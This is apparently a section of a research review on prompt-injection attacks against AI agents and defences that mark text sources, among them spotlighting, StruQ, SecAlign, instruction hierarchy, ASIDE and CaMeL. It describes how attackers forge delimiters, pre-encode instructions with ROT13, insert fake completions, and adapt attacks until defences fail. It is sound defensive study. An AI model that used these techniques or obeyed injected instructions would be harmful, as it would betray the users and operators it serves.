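A fixed test replays attacks written earlier, often against older models. An adaptive tester sees how the system responds, changes the attack and tries again. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the non-adaptive attacker uses one default design and knows nothing about the defence, while the adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds.

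Defences that block ready-made attacks can fail against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new study used automated methods that improved their attempts from feedback, and an online competition with more than 500 people. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that relied on extra prompting, the success rate was as low as 1 per cent with a benchmark's ready-made attacks and above 95 per cent with an automated search. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports breaking all eight defences it examined.

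One reason for the gap between the two kinds of test is that a benchmark score is an average over a list of attacks, while an attacker needs only one version that works. Another is that developers can train a model on known attacks or similar ones, so a high score may show only that the model recognises the attacks on the list. Ye and colleagues take the gap as evidence that current models rely on memorised attacks, since rewording an attack shouldn't help against a model that identifies where text came from.

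That inference is plausible but not certain, because an adaptive attacker might also find wording that persuades a model even when it has correctly identified the text as a web page. With either failure, attacks would succeed rarely on a fixed test and often under adaptive attack. A fixed test could distinguish the two by including requests that resemble no known attack, such as the one for a pancake recipe. A model that relied on memorised attacks would obey these requests more often than familiar ones, while a model that identified roles correctly would ignore both.

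Results from adaptive attacks also have limits. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a defence can fail at all, so they assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model. Most real attackers have fewer resources. The researchers also tested defences added to models available in 2025, so the attack success rates don't describe today's frontier models.

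Developers have begun to use adaptive attackers themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained a model to find new weaknesses to fix before release. An adaptive attacker is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But if OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red, their low failure rates against it may partly reflect familiarity with its methods.

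According to The Hacker News (2026), one class of attacks using injected text that imitates reasoning succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have become better at telling its own reasoning from outside text, or it may have learned to recognise this kind of attack. OpenAI could find out by running role probes on both models, but outsiders can't because they don't have access to the models' activations.

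## Can sources be marked so that a model does not confuse them?

Developers can mark sources well enough to stop many injections, but most marks separate instructions from data, and few separate a model's own output from everything else. Developers can put a mark in the text, in the numbers that represent each token, or in software outside the model, and they can train a model to take it into account. Most of these methods would do little to prevent the export agent's mistake, which began with its own guess rather than an attack.

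### Symbols added to the text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed changing outside text before the model reads it. They described three methods:

- **Delimiting** puts symbols such as << and >> around a document.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a symbol, so "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner".
- **Encoding** rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

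In each case the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

They tested this on 1,000 documents, each containing a hidden instruction to reply with only a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack's success rate. Datamarking lowered it from about 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and encoding lowered it to zero. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, while GPT-4 still did well. The tests covered 2023 models and one very simple attack.

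An attacker who knows the delimiter can type >> and follow it with an instruction that seems to come from outside the document. An attack written without spaces gets no datamarks. Some codes, such as ROT13, can even help the attacker. ROT13 shifts each letter by 13 places, so applying it twice restores the original text. If the attacker applies it to the instruction in advance, the defence turns the instruction back into plain English. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend codes that an attacker can't exploit in this way, and marks chosen at random for each call. A five-character mark drawn from 30 symbols has about 24 million possible values.

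A random mark is hard to forge, but the model may still ignore it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually beat defences based on prompting, and Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that symbols inserted every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack phrases. If so, the symbols help more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where the text came from. Researchers could test this by inserting the same symbols without explaining them in the system prompt. If attacks failed just as often, the model wouldn't be using the symbols as a label.

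Spotlighting is still a standard baseline for newer defences. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version for agents that wraps every tool result in « and ». This version does not mark assistant turns, including any guesses in them.

### Training a model to respect the marks

Old telephone networks had a similar problem because they carried control signals and voices on the same line. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, recount how one caller got free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz control tone into the handset. Telephone companies solved this by moving the signals to a separate channel. StruQ tries to give a language model a separate channel for instructions.

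In StruQ, ordinary software receives the developer's instruction and the outside data separately. It joins them with reserved separators and deletes any copies of those separators from the data. StruQ also trains the model to ignore extra instructions placed in the data. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, every handwritten attack succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. But an attack that used the model's own gradients to search for effective wording succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama, down from 97 per cent.

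Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to what the training rewards. StruQ minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x),

where x is an input that contains an injection and y_w is the answer to the developer's instruction. This makes the right answer more likely, but a model has so many possible answers that the answer to the injected instruction, y_l, may stay likely too. SecAlign shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer y_w. The strongest attack in its tests succeeded 8 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Later work, *May I have your Attention?* (2025), reports breaking defences of this kind with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

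Some of these attacks imitate the model's own output. In a completion attack, the attacker writes a fake answer to the developer's request inside the data, then adds a new instruction, so that the first task seems finished. SecAlign's training includes such attacks, so the model learns that an answer inside the data isn't its own. This is one of the few defences against injections that also teach a model something about its own output. The training wouldn't help against a prefill, because a prefill appears where the model's own answer belongs.

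StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only two kinds of text, instructions and data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) train a model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results, and to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. The paper compares earlier models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary conversation data also teaches models to trust system and user text more than tool results. A harness that puts text under the wrong tag may therefore give it authority it shouldn't have.

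Newer work uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow the instruction hierarchy, on conflicts where a program can check which instruction the model followed. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trains frontier models this way and tests them with human attackers. Its approach depends on the model generalizing to situations that no program can grade.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

In training and in most tests, malicious instructions appear only in low-privilege text. A model that resists attacks may therefore have memorised them without learning to use the source marks.

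In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 on data based on the instruction hierarchy. They gave the model a system prompt telling it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, then added a sentence telling it to ignore the constraints, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Before training, the model refused 100 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system prompt. After training, the rates were 99.8 and 99.2 per cent, so the training had made the model less sensitive to where the sentence came from.

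They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be either data or an instruction. In one, the system prompt instructed the model to name the kind of answer a question called for, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply was "Hypothetical", not an opinion about immortality. After training, the model resisted 33 to 90 per cent of attacks, depending on which of four sets was used, up from 0 to 10 per cent.

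When the researchers swapped the text of the system and user messages, however, the model's answers hardly changed. It was following whichever text contained the kind of task it had seen in system prompts. Adding swapped examples to the training data increased its resistance, to between 72 and 96 per cent, but the model then relied on position. On one attack, inserting general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction lowered its accuracy from 100 per cent to below 50. The model also failed when the researchers changed only the position IDs, the numbers that encode where each token stands. It had learned to treat text near the beginning as authoritative, much as gpt-oss-20b seems to.

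The proposed remedy is to leave a gap in the position numbers after the system prompt. If the prompt ends at position 7 and the gap is 512, the next token is numbered 520 instead of 8. With this gap, 62 per cent of attempts to extract Llama's system prompt failed, up from 33 per cent, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. But the share of failed attempts to hijack its task rose only from 33 to 37 per cent. An agent would probably need more than this, because its context switches between sources many times and a gap shows only that the source has changed, not which source comes next.

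Tests of conflicting instructions also suggest that models follow the hierarchy unreliably. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, found that six models didn't consistently put the system prompt above the user, even in simple formatting conflicts. The models often favoured one type of instruction, whichever role it came from. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that the best of 13 models scored 42.7 per cent on ManyIH-Bench, a newer benchmark with up to twelve levels of authority. An agent typically has only four or five kinds of source, so it may have less difficulty than that score suggests.

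These benchmarks also provide little evidence about how models treat self-generated text. One of them, IHEval, covers conversation history and tool results, but *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval's tool calls are written in advance. The model therefore reads a history it didn't produce. Ranking instructions also wouldn't help the export agent judge how far to believe its own "three", since "the library tries three times" isn't an instruction.

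### A mark on every token

Tags and delimiters mark only the edges of a passage, and attackers can often copy them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a mark is secure only if no text can reproduce it. Such a mark could go in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model's first layer. Normally a token has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or a web page.

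*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second list of numbers that depends on the source:

embedding = E_token[word] + E_segment[source]

During training, the model learns one such list for each kind of source. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) gives system, user, data and output as a possible set of sources. With that set, the model's own words would get a different mark from the user's words.

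Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data by 90 degrees instead. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the word "delete" was (3, 1). If the word belongs to an instruction, the model receives (3, 1). If it belongs to a web page, the software first applies the rotation:

(x, y) → (−y, x), so (3, 1) → (−1, 3)

If the vector for "file" is (1, 2), a 90-degree rotation changes it to (−2, 1) when the word appears on the web page. Every token on the page gets the same rotation, which preserves the distances between them, so the relations that the model has learned between words survive. The hundredth word also shows its source as clearly as the first, whereas with a delimiter the model has to carry that information forward from the start of the page. An attacker who controls the words on the page cannot use them to turn the rotation off.

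In two dimensions, another word might already have the embedding (−1, 3), which would make the source ambiguous. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, so such an overlap is much less likely. ASIDE splits these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair in the same way.

Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They compared ASIDE with models that had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining the tokens. On four sets of indirect attacks, ASIDE lowered the average success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, 15.3 to 8.8, 45.6 to 28.1 and 45 to 36. On two of the four sets of direct attacks, it had little or no effect on average, and some attacks succeeded more often against some models. On one of those two sets, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.0 to 78.4 per cent. Segment embeddings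 were barely better than special tokens against indirect attacks.

The researchers also trained probes to tell instructions from data in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. With both segment embeddings and ASIDE, the probes were perfectly accurate at the start of the model. In later layers, accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the level of the model with special tokens, while accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest. To test whether ASIDE's rotation caused the improvement, the researchers removed it from the injected instructions alone, and the model obeyed them almost twice as often.

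Even so, in two of the four sets, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded against ASIDE. The source of the text could be read perfectly from the first layer, so a model can have an accurate mark and still follow an attack. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so the model had no earlier output to confuse with anything else.

### Records kept outside the model

Software can also track sources and block dangerous actions, so that safety no longer depends on what the model notices. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks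 these records against a set of rules.

For the export task, the program might fetch the web page and have the quarantined model find the timeout. The program would then multiply the timeout by three and write the result to the configuration file. The privileged model would never see the page's request for a pancake recipe. The page's author could still replace the 30 with another number, but a rule could require approval before the program writes a value from the web to the file.

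The "three" would pass checks more easily, because the privileged model wrote it into the program as a constant. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that checks such programs before they run. Its default settings give constants the highest level of trust, above values supplied by the user. The system would therefore treat the number from the web page as untrusted and accept the guessed "three".

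The rules also stop agents from completing some legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, three times each. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 66.7 per cent of the runs without the rules and 37.5 per cent with them. The rules blocked every attack in the runs that finished. These completion rates are uncertain because there were so few tasks, but a second model showed a similar drop. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that such systems reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

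Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because people who use an agent without such rules often have to approve its actions one by one. They also reduced the drawbacks of the rules by telling the agent about them and the labels, so that it could plan around them. Their agent completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without human help than an earlier system, FIDES. It could also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

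Letting the agent relax the rules brings back some risk. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark data as trusted when it writes its program. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75 per cent of the banking runs, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures came from a task that required the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The records correctly showed that the payment details came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to follow the file.

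FIDES comes closest to labelling what a model writes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each message as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The model's reply inherits the combined label of everything it read:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U

These labels show whether an attacker could have influenced the text, but they weren't designed to show whether the model had any grounds for what it wrote. If the export agent guessed "three" after reading only the user's request, the guess would be labeled trusted. If it later read the web page and then correctly worked out that 17 × 24 = 408, that answer would be labeled untrusted.

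### What a mark for the model's own words would need

The harness would have to record the source of the text when the model writes it. At that point, it can log which model produced each token, what was in the model's context and which tools the model had used. It may also be able to log each token's probability. A probability of only 0.5 for a token such as "three" is a useful warning, and it would be hard to recover after the context had changed. The record would also reveal prefills, because no sampler would have produced those tokens. The model shouldn't be able to edit the record, because it could then mark a guess as checked.

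Recording only that the model wrote something might do harm, because models already rate some of their own work too leniently when it appears in their own turn. This is one reason to review work in a fresh session. The record for "three" should therefore also show that no tool result supported it. Software can't determine whether the model remembered the number correctly from its training data, but it can show that the agent never looked it up.

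The harness would also have to keep the mark when it summarises, trims or reloads the conversation. For an exact reload, it could store a cryptographic signature with each passage and reject the mark if the text had changed. Summaries are harder, because the model writes new sentences that mix sources. For example, the summary "Library tries three times, 30 seconds per attempt" needs one link to the guess and another to the web page. If the whole sentence inherits every label in the old context, the labels no longer show which number came from which source. If the model supplies the links itself, it can get them wrong, so the harness should at least check that each linked passage contains the claim. When the harness prunes old turns, it has to keep the record of a deleted passage for as long as anything depends on it.

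Ordinary programs can lose source marks in this way too. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL's interpreter inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the value became trusted.

Finally, the model would need training to use the mark. Segment embeddings could include a separate class for the model's own output, and Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more kinds of source. The harness would apply the "own output" mark only to tokens the model had sampled. The model would then process its own "three" differently from a "three" someone else had placed in its turn, which ordinary models don't do.

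To avoid the shortcuts that Wang, Jiang and colleagues found, the training data should put the same sentences under every mark, in many styles and positions. Training should also reward the model for checking its unsupported guesses and for reusing results it has already verified.

Nobody appears to have tested a mark like this through a long task with compaction. One test would change only the record attached to "three" in the export agent's context, from "no source" to "read in the library's documentation". An agent that used the mark would look up the number in the first case and go straight to the calculation in the second.
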